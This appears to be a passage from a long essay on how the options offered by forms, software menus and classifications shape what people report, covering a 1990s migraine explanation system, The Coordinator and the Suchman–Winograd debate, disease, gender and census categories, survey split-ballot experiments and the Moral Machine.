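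Forsythe and other fieldworkers then spent 70 hours observing consultations at seven sites in and around Pittsburgh. They saw 78 neurology patients, 29 of whom had headaches, and taped 36 of the consultations. They also interviewed 12 people with migraine outside the clinic, for a little over an hour each, to learn what patients might not be telling their doctors. The team compiled a list of 166 information needs from the consultations and interviews. Some were questions in the patients' own words, and others were remarks the team had rewritten as questions.

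Both expectations were wrong. Patients typically knew a great deal about migraine, but they had learned it from experience, and their knowledge was of a different sort from a neurologist's. They most wanted to know whether they had something major, such as a brain tumour or a stroke. After that they wanted to know how the illness fitted with what they knew of their own bodies and lives, what they would have to do about it, and why it was happening to them. They were least interested in what a migraine is and how the drugs work, the questions the team had expected to come first.

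Patients seldom told their doctors that they feared a tumour or stroke, which helps explain why the neurologists had misjudged them. A program that learned from transcripts of consultations could easily have made the same mistake. The team had the program address the fear in the information it gave every user, whether or not they asked.

A few dozen patients are enough to cast serious doubt on the idea that patients mainly want textbook facts, but too few to establish that everyone with migraine ranks their concerns in the same order. Buchanan and colleagues proposed this shared ranking only as a hypothesis, and they also noticed that people moved up and down it. Some patients knew they had survived every previous attack but still feared, during a severe one, that they would die.

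In *Using Ethnography in the Design of an Explanation System*, Forsythe (1995) argued more generally that designers had made much more progress in building systems that could hold a dialogue with users than in finding out what those users wanted to know. She also argued that the explanations these systems gave should draw on more types of knowledge.

### Checkboxes and ready-made questions

The part of the program that took the patient's history had 104 possible questions but showed about 50 on average, because some appeared only after particular answers. Patients answered by ticking boxes or, when asked where the pain was, by clicking on a drawing of a head.

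One screen listed twelve things in a patient's surroundings that might bring on a headache, from bright lights and smoke to tight clothing. The remaining option was a button marked "none". A patient whose trigger was not listed could truthfully press it, but the program would then store the same answer as for a patient with no trigger. A screen about drugs containing ergotamine was more carefully designed, with a separate option for people who thought they might have taken one but did not recognise any of the names.

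The wording of a question could also carry an assumption. In *Designing computer-based frameworks that facilitate doctor–patient collaboration*, Buchanan, Carenini and colleagues (1998) discuss questions about weekends, which doctors ask because many people sleep later and drink less coffee then, and either change can set off a migraine. For someone who works shifts or Saturdays, the question should be about days off. The team later let patients ask why a question was there, so that they could work out what the doctor wanted to know and answer accordingly. This made it possible to correct for the form's assumptions, though it left some of that work to the patient.

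The answers went into a patient model, a stored description of the patient. The doctor or a nurse added the diagnosis and the prescription, and the program used the model to compose an information sheet. Patients could then click on a highlighted word for a menu of questions about it. Clicking on "migraine", for example, brought up five questions, including "What causes migraine?" and "Will I have migraine my whole life?" The menus changed with the patient model and with what the patient had already read. Whether hormones appeared among the possible triggers, for instance, depended on the patient's sex.

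The team had considered letting patients type questions in their own words, but software of the time could not interpret free English well enough and could not have answered many of the questions anyway. In 1998, Buchanan and colleagues added that confused people may not know what to ask, and that a list can suggest questions they had not thought of.

These are all good reasons, but they mean that the menus reflected the limits of the program's information as well as the interests of patients. In an example from the 1998 article, a patient who clicked on ibuprofen saw a question about its side effects, but a patient who clicked on oestrogen replacement therapy did not, because the program had no information on that therapy's side effects. A patient could not tell from a missing question whether the designers thought it unimportant or lacked the answer.

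Buchanan and colleagues tried the system on 16 people with symptoms of migraine, three of whom also saw a neurologist as part of the trial. All 16 said they could usually find an answer that applied to them, but six could think of something their doctor needed to know about their headaches that the program's questions had not covered. These findings are compatible because a form can offer a suitable answer to every question it contains and still omit an important question.

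People responded well to the explanations. All 16 would recommend the program to a friend, and 12 had learned something they would not have asked their doctor about, but only nine thought the information would help them manage their headaches better. Half found something in it confusing or inappropriate, which the team attributed mostly to wording. One person had never thought of food as a trigger until she saw the options on the screen, and she left with some ideas of what to watch for.

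Her remark suggests that the menu itself changed what she would tell a doctor next time. But it is only one remark, and the trial had no comparison group of people who answered open questions or read a leaflet. An interviewer also sat with the users throughout, which may have made them more polite about the program. The trial shows that patients could use the system and liked it, but not how far the lists altered their answers.

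### Where Forsythe and her colleagues disagreed

In her 1996 article *New Bottles, Old Wine*, Forsythe concluded that the system still embodied a physician's point of view. This was a severe judgment on a project that had set out to learn from patients, and she had led its fieldwork. Her co-authors had been much more positive. In their joint 1995 article, the team said the fieldwork had challenged the designers' assumptions and supplied data on what patients really needed to know.

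The two sides agreed about what patients wanted, since Forsythe's colleagues adopted the hierarchy of concerns from her fieldwork. They also largely agreed about whose view the program presented. The 1998 article, which Forsythe did not co-write and which does not cite her critique, states openly that the system "must not contradict the physician", since this would undermine patients' confidence in their diagnosis and treatment. It also says that the program presents the physician's point of view first, then lets patients explore alternative treatments, or symptoms that might point to something other than migraine. Some features described in the article did not yet exist, so it is partly an account of what the team hoped to build.

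Details of the design support Forsythe's argument. Although the team had found that patients know a great deal from experience, the program's facts about migraine came from a medical expert, textbooks and literature written for patients. Patients' comments therefore shaped the questions on the menus much more than they shaped the facts in the answers. Doctors would also be able to edit the questions, answer choices and explanations, but patients would not.

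The clearest evidence is how the program handled a question once a patient had chosen it. Patients in the fieldwork had expressed a need to know "Will I have migraine my whole life?" When a patient selected this question, the program translated it into an internal goal called "alleviate fears", applied to the fear that the disease is permanent. It then searched for a strategy to achieve that goal. The 1995 article prints two strategies for women who have not reached the menopause, and both consist of good news. One tells the patient that migraine tends to improve after the menopause, and the other adds that it tends to improve with age.

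A patient might have asked out of fear, but might equally have wanted to decide whether to change jobs. The journey planner's code for fewest changes left out the passenger's reason for wanting them, whereas the migraine program added a reason, one that a doctor trying to reassure a patient might have assumed. Someone looking only at the menu would have missed the designers' assumption, because the menu showed a patient's question in a patient's words and the assumption was in the request it produced.

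Her colleagues could reply that the fieldwork had shown that patients needed reassurance. They could also point out that once it was clear how many patients were worried about tumours, a clinician on the team began to raise the subject with later patients without being asked. One woman in the trial, who had given up on treatment and was trying to live with severe headaches, made another appointment with the neurologist after reading the program's text. If the purpose was to help doctors and patients understand each other, these are successes, though only anecdotal ones.

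The disagreement was therefore about what it means to take the patient's side. For Forsythe's colleagues, it meant finding out what patients wanted to know and then telling them, in words they could follow, what their doctors would have said with more time. Forsythe had a stricter standard. She had written in 1995 that a system should take account of its users' perspective as well as meet their information needs, and the program did much better at meeting those needs than at taking account of patients' perspective. Fieldwork corrected the team's wrong guess about patients' questions because everyone on the team was prepared to treat it as a mistake. It did not change the priority given to the doctor's view, because most of the team did not consider that a mistake.

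The two standards give different results for a patient whose diagnosis is wrong. The program took the diagnosis from the doctor and had no way to check it. Its sample information sheet included these lines for patients afraid of a tumour or a stroke: "Do not worry. You were diagnosed as suffering from migraine." It added that the physical examination had been normal, which made more serious causes very unlikely. This is sensible advice for most people, and a program of the 1990s could not reasonably have overruled a neurologist. But patients who ask whether they have something major are partly asking whether the diagnosis is right, and the program's reply mainly repeated the diagnosis.

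## Categories in office software, medicine and official forms

The migraine program assigned a purpose to a patient's question without showing the patient that purpose. The Coordinator, an office message system in commercial use in the 1980s, had users pick the purpose of their own messages from a menu. This led to a long dispute about who should define such categories. The same dispute arises over lists of diseases, genders and races, where the people being classified often have no say in the list.

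### Messages labelled as requests and promises

The theory behind The Coordinator began with the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that people often use sentences to do things. Someone who says "I pronounce you husband and wife" in the right circumstances marries a couple, and the sentence is neither true nor false. John Searle later sorted such speech acts into five kinds, which Winograd summarises in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (1987). An assertive commits the speaker to something being true. A directive tries to get the hearer to do something, and a commissive commits the speaker to doing something later. A declaration makes something so, as in the wedding, and an expressive conveys a feeling, as an apology does. The words alone don't always show which kind a speaker means. "It's cold in here" can be an assertive about the temperature, but when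 a master says it to a servant, it is probably a directive.

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Fernando Flores, who had taught communication to managers, believed that organisations run mainly on directives and commissives, which they called requests and promises. In *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction* (Flores, Graves and colleagues, 1988), they and two colleagues explained how they had built this idea into their software, The Coordinator. They argued that managers already had plenty of information but needed a way to keep track of who had asked for what and who had agreed to do it.

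A user starting a message chose "Request" or "Offer", or opened a "conversation for possibilities", in which nobody had asked for anything yet. Choosing "Request" brought up a template with slots for the recipient and the subject, and the prompt "What is your request?" The user could type anything in reply, and the software did not interpret it. Two colleagues who often went to lunch together could make a request with the single word "Noon?" The template also had optional dates for a reply, for finishing the job and for an alert.

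The recipient then chose from a menu of eight answers. Four dealt with the request itself: promise, decline, counter-offer, or report that the job was done. The others let the recipient acknowledge the message, send an interim report, say when a decision would come, or write a "free-form" note. Choosing "Promise" produced the sentence "I promise to do as you request", and the designers found that a surprising number of replies needed nothing more. The software tracked each conversation and offered only moves that made sense next, so someone who had promised could later cancel but could no longer decline.

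The designers knew that the labels changed what people could say. Flores and colleagues acknowledged that a sender could not leave it unclear whether a message was a request, and would find it hard to "suggest" something just to see how the recipient took it. The free-form option only partly solved this problem, because everyone knew that senders could choose "Request", so a recipient could interpret a free-form message as not asking for anything.

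Suppose a junior accountant wants to tell her manager that somebody might look again at Thursday's figures. In ordinary email, the manager can take this as a request, a warning or a passing remark. In The Coordinator, she must first decide whether she is making a request of her manager. Calling it a request may seem presumptuous, but calling it something else gives the manager a reason to ignore her. Either way, the system records a more definite intention than she had.

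### Suchman's charge and Winograd's reply

Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, argued that building speech act theory into software introduced "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions". She objected partly to the theory itself, which treats an intention as something a speaker already has and then expresses. Researchers who record real conversations find that speakers adjust what they mean as they see how listeners respond, which makes it hard for anyone else to say which speech act a remark was. The Coordinator avoided this problem by having speakers classify their own remarks. This assumed that they either had a definite intention to report or would benefit from forming one.

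The rest of her objection was about power. She took an example from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who had studied how American teenagers talked about cars. Adults had given them the category "teenager", but "hotrodder" was their own, and they decided who belonged and how members should behave. Suchman concluded that people fight over categories because categories help to control people. Office workers who used The Coordinator got their categories from computer scientists and managers, and the software kept a lasting record that colleagues could use to hold them to account.

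She also thought the designers contradicted themselves. They offered the system as a cure for a "panicked, confused atmosphere", but said it worked best where people were already confident about their position and authority. She inferred that it was a tool for reproducing an established order. This seems a little unfair, because people in an office with clear lines of authority can still lose track of who promised what. But the designers' remark suggests that the system suited people with secure positions better than people without them.

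In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) replied with a story about his grandfather, who ran a small business out of his pocket, paying for things from it and putting customers' money in. This worked until the business grew and he needed to know how much had come in and for what. Winograd argued that a company with 10,000 employees around the world needs a standard way to record commitments, just as it needs standard accounts. He also thought Suchman had mistaken a practical tool for a complete theory of human behaviour. Such a tool, like a notation for dance steps, doesn't stop anyone from studying the same activity in other ways.

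The analogy is a good argument that standard categories don't serve only the people in charge, since two firms could not compare their accounts and close a deal without them. But bookkeeping is also a means of control, as the story suggests: once the grandfather had an employee or two, he grew more cautious about whose pockets the money went into. Talk also differs from money, because whether a remark counts as a request may depend on who made it and to whom, while ten dollars is the same amount whoever records it.

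Winograd conceded that explicit records of commitments suit some settings better than others, that the people who do the work have to help describe it, and that it is dangerous to believe any description captures everything meaningful in a situation. The Coordinator and similar later systems had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for organising researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. People used to email were generally more likely to feel that the structure was an imposition, while people used to paper forms and rigid data-processing programs were more likely to find it helpful. The same menu can therefore reduce or increase users' freedom, depending on what it replaces.

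### What the commentators added

Twelve commentaries on the dispute followed, and Suchman (1995) answered them in *Speech Acts and Voices*. Michael Lynch made the most useful point, separating two claims that the designers had treated as one. The first was that The Coordinator made explicit a structure already present in all office work, and the second was that an office could usefully hold its members to such a structure. Because the first claim describes how people talk and the second proposes a rule, evidence against the description need not count against the rule.

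Suchman has the stronger argument about the description. In 1988, Flores and colleagues called requests and promises "universal with respect to time and culture". By 1994, Winograd was defending only "a (but not the) valid theory", to be judged by whether it was useful. According to the 1988 article, the programmers who adapted The Coordinator for Italy were also told to avoid the Italian word for "request", because only the government requests and other people "invite". The designers thought both words described the same act, but users have to pick one of the words from a menu, and colleagues will read it.

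Winograd has the stronger argument about the rule, at least in its modest form. Some organisations need shared categories for commitments, and Suchman did not deny it. By 1995 she said her question was who produces the categories, for whom and with what aims. When Bill Curtis, another commentator, wrote that people would judge this kind of software mainly on performance, she answered that deciding what counts as good performance is itself political. Winograd's concession about taking part partly addresses her concern, but people can take part in describing the work without having the power to reject the description.

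Dave Randall doubted that categories have any political force apart from what people do with them. Suchman had mentioned missionaries who banned native names, and Randall asked whether the new names or the ban cut later generations off from their past. She answered, "Both". But she admitted to being "deeply undecided" about how far an object's design shapes what people do with it, the question that divides Pitt from his critics. Wanda Orlikowski held that categories can enable people as well as constrain them, and that only a study of a particular system, its setting and its users can show which they do.

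Nobody in the exchange had done such a study of The Coordinator. Richard Harper called this a missed opportunity, and Suchman agreed that she had critiqued what the designers wrote. She had cited field reports that users used some features and ignored others as they liked. These reports weaken the designers' claim that a coherent theory made the system work, but they also weaken her charge that the system disciplined its users, because categories that people can ignore do not discipline them very strictly.

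Grudin's *Groupware and Social Dynamics* describes a clearer case of a category changing what people report. When an employee reported a "priority problem", a company's work management software asked them to send progress reports to the chief executive. Employees stopped reporting such problems. When the software alerted an administrator to their silence, they wrote a program that periodically opened files and changed the dates. The system was of little use after that, and the company eventually removed it. The label's wording was harmless, but employees avoided it because of what happened when they chose it. Anyone relying on the system's records would have concluded that the company had very few urgent problems.

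### Causes of death and the residual category

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examined the history of such lists in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). An ideal classification would follow one consistent principle, have no overlapping categories and leave nothing out. Bowker and Star argued that no classification in use meets this standard. Each is a compromise, which people stop noticing once it is part of the forms and software they use every day.

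Bowker and Star's main medical example is the International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to record causes of death. It grew out of a list that the French statistician Jacques Bertillon presented in 1893. According to Bowker and Star, the early list had about two hundred entries because that was how many fit on the census sheets of the time. Statisticians want the categories to stay the same so they can compare one decade with another, while doctors want new ones as medicine advances.

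No list of diseases can be complete, so the International Classification of Diseases has many residual categories, with names such as "other" and "not elsewhere classified". These make the list look complete because every death gets a code, but the count for a residual category can combine unrelated diseases. If a hundred people died of "other" infections, the figure is the same whether they had a hundred different infections or all had the same new one.

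A fixed list of diseases can obscure a new one, as happened with AIDS. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, but the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, in use since 1979, had no entry for it. American statisticians introduced separate codes for deaths from HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, only with the figures for 1987. Until then, coders put these deaths under several existing headings, including a type of immune deficiency and pneumocystosis, a lung infection that the classification listed among "other and unspecified infectious and parasitic diseases". Nobody had designed the list to conceal an epidemic, but it would have made this one hard to find in the tables of deaths. Doctors discovered it from clusters of patients with unusual illnesses.

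Adding entries to a list is sometimes a poor remedy. Winograd gives the example of a hospital computer that records each patient's diet as one of a fixed set, such as "no salt" or "diabetic". If doctors start prescribing low-cholesterol versions of the existing diets, the hospital needs a second entry for every diet. With *d* diets and *k* independent modifications, the list needs *d* × 2^*k* entries, so ten diets and three modifications require eighty. Winograd proposes recording the diet and each modification separately.

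He also suggests a "Notes" field, where staff can write whatever the fixed fields leave out. This is much better than an "other" option. Researchers can recode a death certificate when a new disease is named because it records the doctor's own words, which a tick beside "other" does not. The migraine program's "none" button was worse still, because it served both patients whose trigger was not listed and patients who had no trigger, so the designers could not count how often their list had failed.

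### Facebook's gender field

Users choose from the options on a menu but usually cannot see what the software does with their choice. Rena Bivens examined this gap in *The gender binary will not be deconstructed*, a study of how Facebook handled gender in its first ten years, from 2004 to 2014.

In Facebook's early years, users could leave their gender blank. In 2008, the company began to press them to choose one, partly because its software generated sentences such as "Sam edited themself", which were awkward in English and harder to translate. In February 2014, it gave American users more than fifty additional labels, including "agender", "genderqueer" and "trans woman". Newspapers reported this as a large change, and it did greatly expand what users could put on their profiles.

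Bivens found that the underlying software had changed much less. People opening an account still had to choose female or male, and could pick a custom label only afterwards. Those who did also had to choose a pronoun. The software coded gender as female, male or undefined. Someone who picked a custom label and "she" still counted as female for other purposes, while someone who picked "they" was coded as undefined. Advertisers could still target men, women or everyone.

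Facebook reduced more than fifty visible options to three stored codes. Adding options to a menu does not add stored categories unless someone also changes the rule that connects them. A researcher who saw only the menu would have overestimated how much Facebook's model of its users had changed, and a system trained on the three codes would have had no information about the new labels. Facebook kept the labels for display, but they did not reach the parts of the business that sorted people by gender.

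Bivens argued that the company's commercial interest in selling audiences by gender helps explain the design. This is plausible, since advertising paid for the site, but other explanations fit the same facts. Older parts of the software already relied on the three codes, and rewriting them all would have been expensive. Keeping the custom labels away from advertisers also protected users, because a menu that let anyone aim messages at trans people would have been easy to abuse. Studying the software from outside is a much better way to learn what it did with a user's choice than why it was designed that way.

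### Race and sex on American government forms

The reasons behind official categories are better documented, because governments often have to publish proposals and invite comments. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, sets the categories for race and ethnicity that federal agencies use. It issued the first common standards in 1977, because agencies needed comparable figures to enforce civil rights laws and Congress had asked for better data on Americans of Spanish origin. The standards listed four races: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. A separate category recorded whether someone was Hispanic.

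People of mixed descent had to choose one race. In the 1990s, some of them, and parents of mixed-race children, campaigned for a "multiracial" option, arguing that a form should not make a child deny one parent. Several civil rights organisations opposed it because they feared it would reduce the recorded numbers of Black people and other minorities and so make discrimination harder to prove. In 1997, OMB rejected the new option but let people tick more than one race. It also separated Pacific Islanders from Asians. Both camps had reasonable arguments, but the campaigners wanted the form to recognise how people saw themselves, while their opponents wanted it to show how groups were treated.

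The standards did not include the residual category "Some Other Race", but the census had long offered it, and many Hispanic people chose it because none of the named races seemed to describe them. When the Census Bureau considered dropping it, Congress passed a law in 2004 that forbids spending money on a census race question without it. OMB, by contrast, can revise the named categories by itself. In the 2020 census, 49.9 million people chose "Some Other Race", alone or with another race, which made it the second-largest group after White.

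OMB revised them again in March 2024. It combined race and Hispanic ethnicity into one question and added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, whom the older standards counted as White. Census Bureau experiments on question wording had supported the change. Some Afro-Latino advocates objected that a single question might lead people to report being Latino but not Black. In 2025, under President Trump, OMB extended agencies' deadlines by six months, to March 2026 for their plans and September 2029 for using the new categories. Late that year, officials said they were reviewing the 2024 standards. A category can therefore be official for years before it appears on most forms, and a later government can withdraw it in the meantime.

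The options for sex changed more abruptly. From 2022, Americans applying for a passport could choose "X" as well as male or female. The State Department defined X as "unspecified or another gender identity", making it a residual category for both people with another gender identity and people who preferred not to answer. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to recognise only two sexes, list only male and female on forms that ask for sex, and stop asking about gender identity. The State Department stopped issuing passports marked X and began requiring passports to show the holder's sex at birth.

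Supporters of the order say that sex is a biological fact and that a government record is useful only if it means the same thing for everyone. Opponents say that an identity document should match the person carrying it, and that transgender people whose passports do not match their appearance risk harassment at borders. A federal court blocked the passport policy for most of those affected. In an interim ruling in November 2025, the Supreme Court allowed the government to enforce the policy while the courts considered whether it was lawful. The majority reasoned that sex at birth, like country of birth, is a historical fact that the government may record. The three dissenting justices thought the majority had given too little weight to the harm to passport holders.

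These records are good evidence of the reasons people gave, and much better evidence than two interviews about a bridge. They are weaker evidence of motive, because people may keep some of their reasons to themselves and a committee's members may agree on a category for different reasons. A case history can also show one consequence of a category, which is the information that the resulting records cannot contain. Census figures from before 2000, for instance, cannot show how many people would have reported two races. Finding out how people would have answered a different question takes an experiment rather than a case history.

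The published cases probably also exaggerate how often a list of options causes trouble, because scholars write about the race question on the census and seldom about the box for a telephone number. Yet some problems may be missed, because a category becomes controversial only when enough people notice that it leaves them out, and people who each tick "other" on their own may never learn how many others do the same.

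## Experiments on how the options offered change the answer

Experimenters can find out how people would have answered a different form by randomly giving each person one of two versions. Survey researchers call this a split-ballot experiment. The two groups are alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the forms. The experiment can show that a list of options changes answers, but it usually can't show why.

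Suppose TfL added "routes with the best-lit walk" to the "Show me" field for half its passengers, and a tenth of them chose it. Some may have wanted such routes all along but had no way to say so on the old list. Others may not have thought about lighting until they saw the option, then realised they already cared about it. Others may have inferred from the option that some of the walks were dark. The option may also have changed what some passengers wanted, so that they would keep avoiding dark streets even if TfL removed it. TfL could not distinguish these explanations by counting how many passengers chose the option.

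### Options missing from the list

In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran some of the best-known split-ballot experiments. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe one about what Americans would most prefer in a job. One group answered in their own words, while the other chose from a card with five entries: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment.

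All but 1 per cent of the people with the card chose one of its five entries, but nearly 60 per cent of the answers people gave in their own words fitted none of them. Many of these people wanted pleasant work, good conditions or a job they liked. The card also made some of its entries more popular. Of the people with the card, 17.2 per cent chose advancement and 59.1 per cent chose accomplishment. Of the others, 1.8 per cent mentioned advancement and 21.3 per cent gave the nearest equivalent to accomplishment. The figures for pay and job security hardly differed between the two groups.

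The card may have been badly written, so Schuman and Presser rewrote it using the answers people had given in their own words, and ran the experiment twice more. The new entries still covered only 58 per cent of the free answers, and the two groups still differed on the entries they had in common. Asking users what they want before writing a list is clearly a good idea, but here the resulting list still produced different answers from an open question.

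The card also affected comparisons between groups. Among people with the card, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement, but there was no such difference among people who answered freely. An employer with only the card's results would have concluded that men and women wanted different things from work. That conclusion could be right, since Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes classifies people more accurately than their own words do.

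Schuman and Scott (1987), in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, asked about 350 Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Half of them heard a list of four problems, deliberately chosen because people rarely volunteer them: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. The interviewers told this group they could name a different problem if they preferred. About 2 per cent of the group without the list named any of the four, but 60 per cent of the group with the list chose one. Public schools alone accounted for about 1 per cent of answers without the list and 32 per cent with it.

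This experiment is often cited to show how strongly a list can influence answers, but it also shows a limit. About 39 per cent of the people who heard the list named something other than its four options. That is far fewer than the 93 per cent who did so without a list, but far more than usually go outside a list they are given. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Among those who heard five options, 58 per cent named the economy, compared with 35 per cent of those who heard none. Those who heard the options could also volunteer another issue, but only 8 per cent did, whereas 43 per cent of those who heard no options named an issue outside the five.

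Counting "other" answers can understate how many people a list of options fails. Pew could have concluded from the off-list answers that its five options failed 8 per cent of voters, but the comparison group suggests a figure several times as high. People seem to use "other" when a list is plainly wrong for them, and to settle for a listed option when the list merely lacks the answer they would have given.

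In *Response alternatives*, Schwarz and Hippler (1990) give several reasons why people answer differently when they choose from a list than when they answer freely. Recognising something on a list is easier than recalling it unaided. People also leave out what seems too obvious to mention, and they may be unsure whether a thought is the kind of answer the researcher wants. A list removes these obstacles for the options on it, though it can still hide other preferences. On this account, some of the voters who picked the economy from Pew's list did care about it most but would not have named it without the list.

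Schuman and Presser warned, in a passage quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, that the wording of an open question can also restrict answers in ways its author never intended. The only way they knew to detect this was to compare open and closed versions systematically. They did not find strong support for the view that open questions are better.

Lists can also produce opinions where there are none. Schuman and Presser asked people about two proposed laws that hardly anyone would have heard of, and 30 per cent gave a view. Adding a "no opinion" option reduced this to 10 per cent or less, so at least two-thirds of the original opinions depended on the lack of an easy way to decline. The same could be true of any required form field.

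### A box for Middle Eastern and North African Americans

The US Census Bureau ran a much larger experiment in 2015, before the government decided to add a Middle Eastern or North African category to its forms. It sent test forms to about 1.2 million households, and half of the designs had a box for this category (Bentley and Jones, 2017). *Overview of 2015 National Content Test Analysis Report on Race & Ethnicity* (Jones and Bentley, 2017) gives the response rate as 51.9 per cent.

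About 85 per cent of the people who reported a Middle Eastern or North African origin wrote it under "White" when the form had no separate box for it, and nearly 80 per cent used the new box when it was offered. Among Iranians, about 80 per cent wrote their origin under "White" on the old design, and 85 per cent wrote it under the new category when the form included it.

The designs also placed the examples "Lebanese" and "Egyptian" differently, under White on forms without the box and under the new category on forms with it. A Lebanese American with the first form was therefore reading what was in effect an instruction to choose White. The experiment measured the combined effect of the box and the examples, so some of the shift may be due to the examples.

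The examples cannot explain all of the results, because many people did not switch to the new box. The Bureau had sampled extra people from groups that some consider Middle Eastern or North African but that its definition left out. About 90 per cent of Armenians answered under "White" without the box, and about 70 per cent still did with it. The share of Somalis answering under "Black" fell from 98 to 94 per cent, though "Somali" was listed as an example under that heading.

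The box probably did not create the identity it recorded. Community leaders had been asking for such a category since the mid-1990s, and Middle Eastern and North African participants in focus groups after the 2010 census had said they did not see themselves in the existing categories. The Bureau also reinterviewed some households. People who identified as Middle Eastern or North African in the reinterview had found it harder to report *only* that identity on forms without the box, so the old form had limited what most of them could express. But some had not reported this identity even when their original form had the box. Bentley and Jones suggest that the term was unfamiliar, or that people of mixed descent describe themselves differently at different times.

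The 2020 census did not include a checkbox for Middle Eastern or North African. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Reporting of Middle Eastern and North African Responses in the 2020 Census*, people answered much as they had on the test forms without the checkbox, so the pattern was not limited to the test.

The 2015 experiment also tested the single question on race and ethnicity that some Afro-Latino advocates opposed. Bentley and Jones found that, compared with separate questions, it made no difference to how many Hispanic people also identified as Black. The single question did change other answers. Roughly 70 per cent of Hispanic respondents chose only "Hispanic", and far fewer people fell into "Some Other Race", where many had apparently been trying to say "Hispanic" a second time.

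### The Moral Machine's forced choices

In the census test, the missing option was one answer among several. On the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, the missing option was a refusal to choose between kinds of people. The site showed users two possible accidents and asked which the car should cause. The victims differed in features such as age, sex, fitness and social status. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), its creators analysed nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They measured the importance of each of nine features by how much it changed a character's chance of survival. For age, this was

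Δ = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

averaged over everything else in the scenes. They found strong preferences for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, and weaker ones for saving women and the physically fit.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that users could not ask the car to ignore features such as a person's sex. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and asked them separate questions about each feature. One group had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that does the reverse. The other group could also choose a car that treats the lives of men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9 per cent chose it. Equal treatment was the second group's most common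 answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

In *Reply to*, the Moral Machine's creators (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues) accepted that users could not explicitly express a preference for equality, but argued that they could still have acted on one. Every scene varied at least two features, so people who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it and decided on another basis. If millions had done so, Δ for age would have been close to zero.

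Bigman and Gray's figures suggest that people who favour equal treatment do not choose at random when forced to choose. If the 97.9 per cent who favoured equality between men and women had each tossed a coin, about half of them would have saved women. Even if the remaining 2.1 per cent had all saved women, the total would have been about 51 per cent, far below the 87.7 per cent that Bigman and Gray found. Most people who would have chosen equal treatment must therefore have favoured women when they had to favour someone. Moral Machine users could also base their choices on other features, so they may have done this less, but nothing in the site's design prevented it.

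The forced answer could still be sincere. Someone may think that a car should ignore sex, but that if it cannot, it should save the woman. It would be wrong to treat the second opinion as an instruction for programming cars, because cars can ignore sex.

Awad and colleagues made the better objection that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, which made the third more attractive. They pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy as the third option. Bigman and Gray had already surveyed 843 Americans using a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent now wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over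 people who broke it.

Bigman and Gray called this last result the only substantial departure from their first study. Awad and colleagues noted that support for equality dropped by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Both descriptions fit the data, because a majority can shrink by 20 points and remain a majority. The new option had a large effect under either wording, though the wording changed the exact percentages.

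Awad and colleagues also had unpublished evidence from 585,531 users who made 13 decisions and then agreed to help explain them by setting nine sliders. Users could move the age slider toward a baby or an elderly person, or leave it in the middle to treat them equally. Equality was the most common setting for sex and fitness, but not for age, where users still preferred to save the young. The two methods clearly disagreed only on social status. Users tended to save high-status characters in the scenes, but most often chose to treat everyone alike on the sliders.

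The sliders let people choose equality, but each slider's default position was a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the forced choices they had just made. Awad and colleagues partly addressed this by checking the users who had moved a given slider, and got similar results, though those users may not have moved it far enough. Preferences about sex, fitness and status seem to depend heavily on whether equality is an option. The evidence on age conflicts, since about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted equal treatment but most slider users did not.

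### Scales and headings

A designer can also change people's answers without leaving out any possible answer. In *Response scales*, Schwarz and colleagues (1985) asked two groups, 132 adults in total, how much television they watched each day. Each group chose from six ranges that covered every possible amount. One group's ranges went from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other's went from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half".

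On the first scale, 16.2 per cent of respondents (11 of 68) reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5 per cent (24 of 64) on the second. With samples this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 36 points.

The scale allowed everyone to give a true answer, and it cannot have changed how much television they had already watched. Few people remember every evening in front of the television, so Schwarz and Hippler argue that they used the scale to estimate their viewing, assuming that the researcher had put typical amounts in the middle. Two other findings support this explanation. The effect disappeared when people could refresh their memories, for instance by looking through a programme guide. And people with the lower scale, who were more likely to find themselves near its top, later rated television as more important in their leisure time.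 In a second experiment, with 79 employees, those given the lower scale were also less satisfied with the variety of things they did.

Respondents can also draw information from the numbers and labels on a scale. Schwarz and Hippler describe a survey that asked German adults to rate their success in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34 per cent placed themselves between 0 and 5. When it ran from −5 to +5, 13 per cent chose the equivalent points, from −5 to 0. People took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success when it appeared next to 0, and outright failure when it appeared next to −5.

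People who read completed forms can make the same inference as people who fill them in. In another study that Schwarz and Hippler describe, experienced doctors were more likely to consider a symptom serious if a patient had reported it "twice a week" on a scale of low frequencies than on a scale of high ones.

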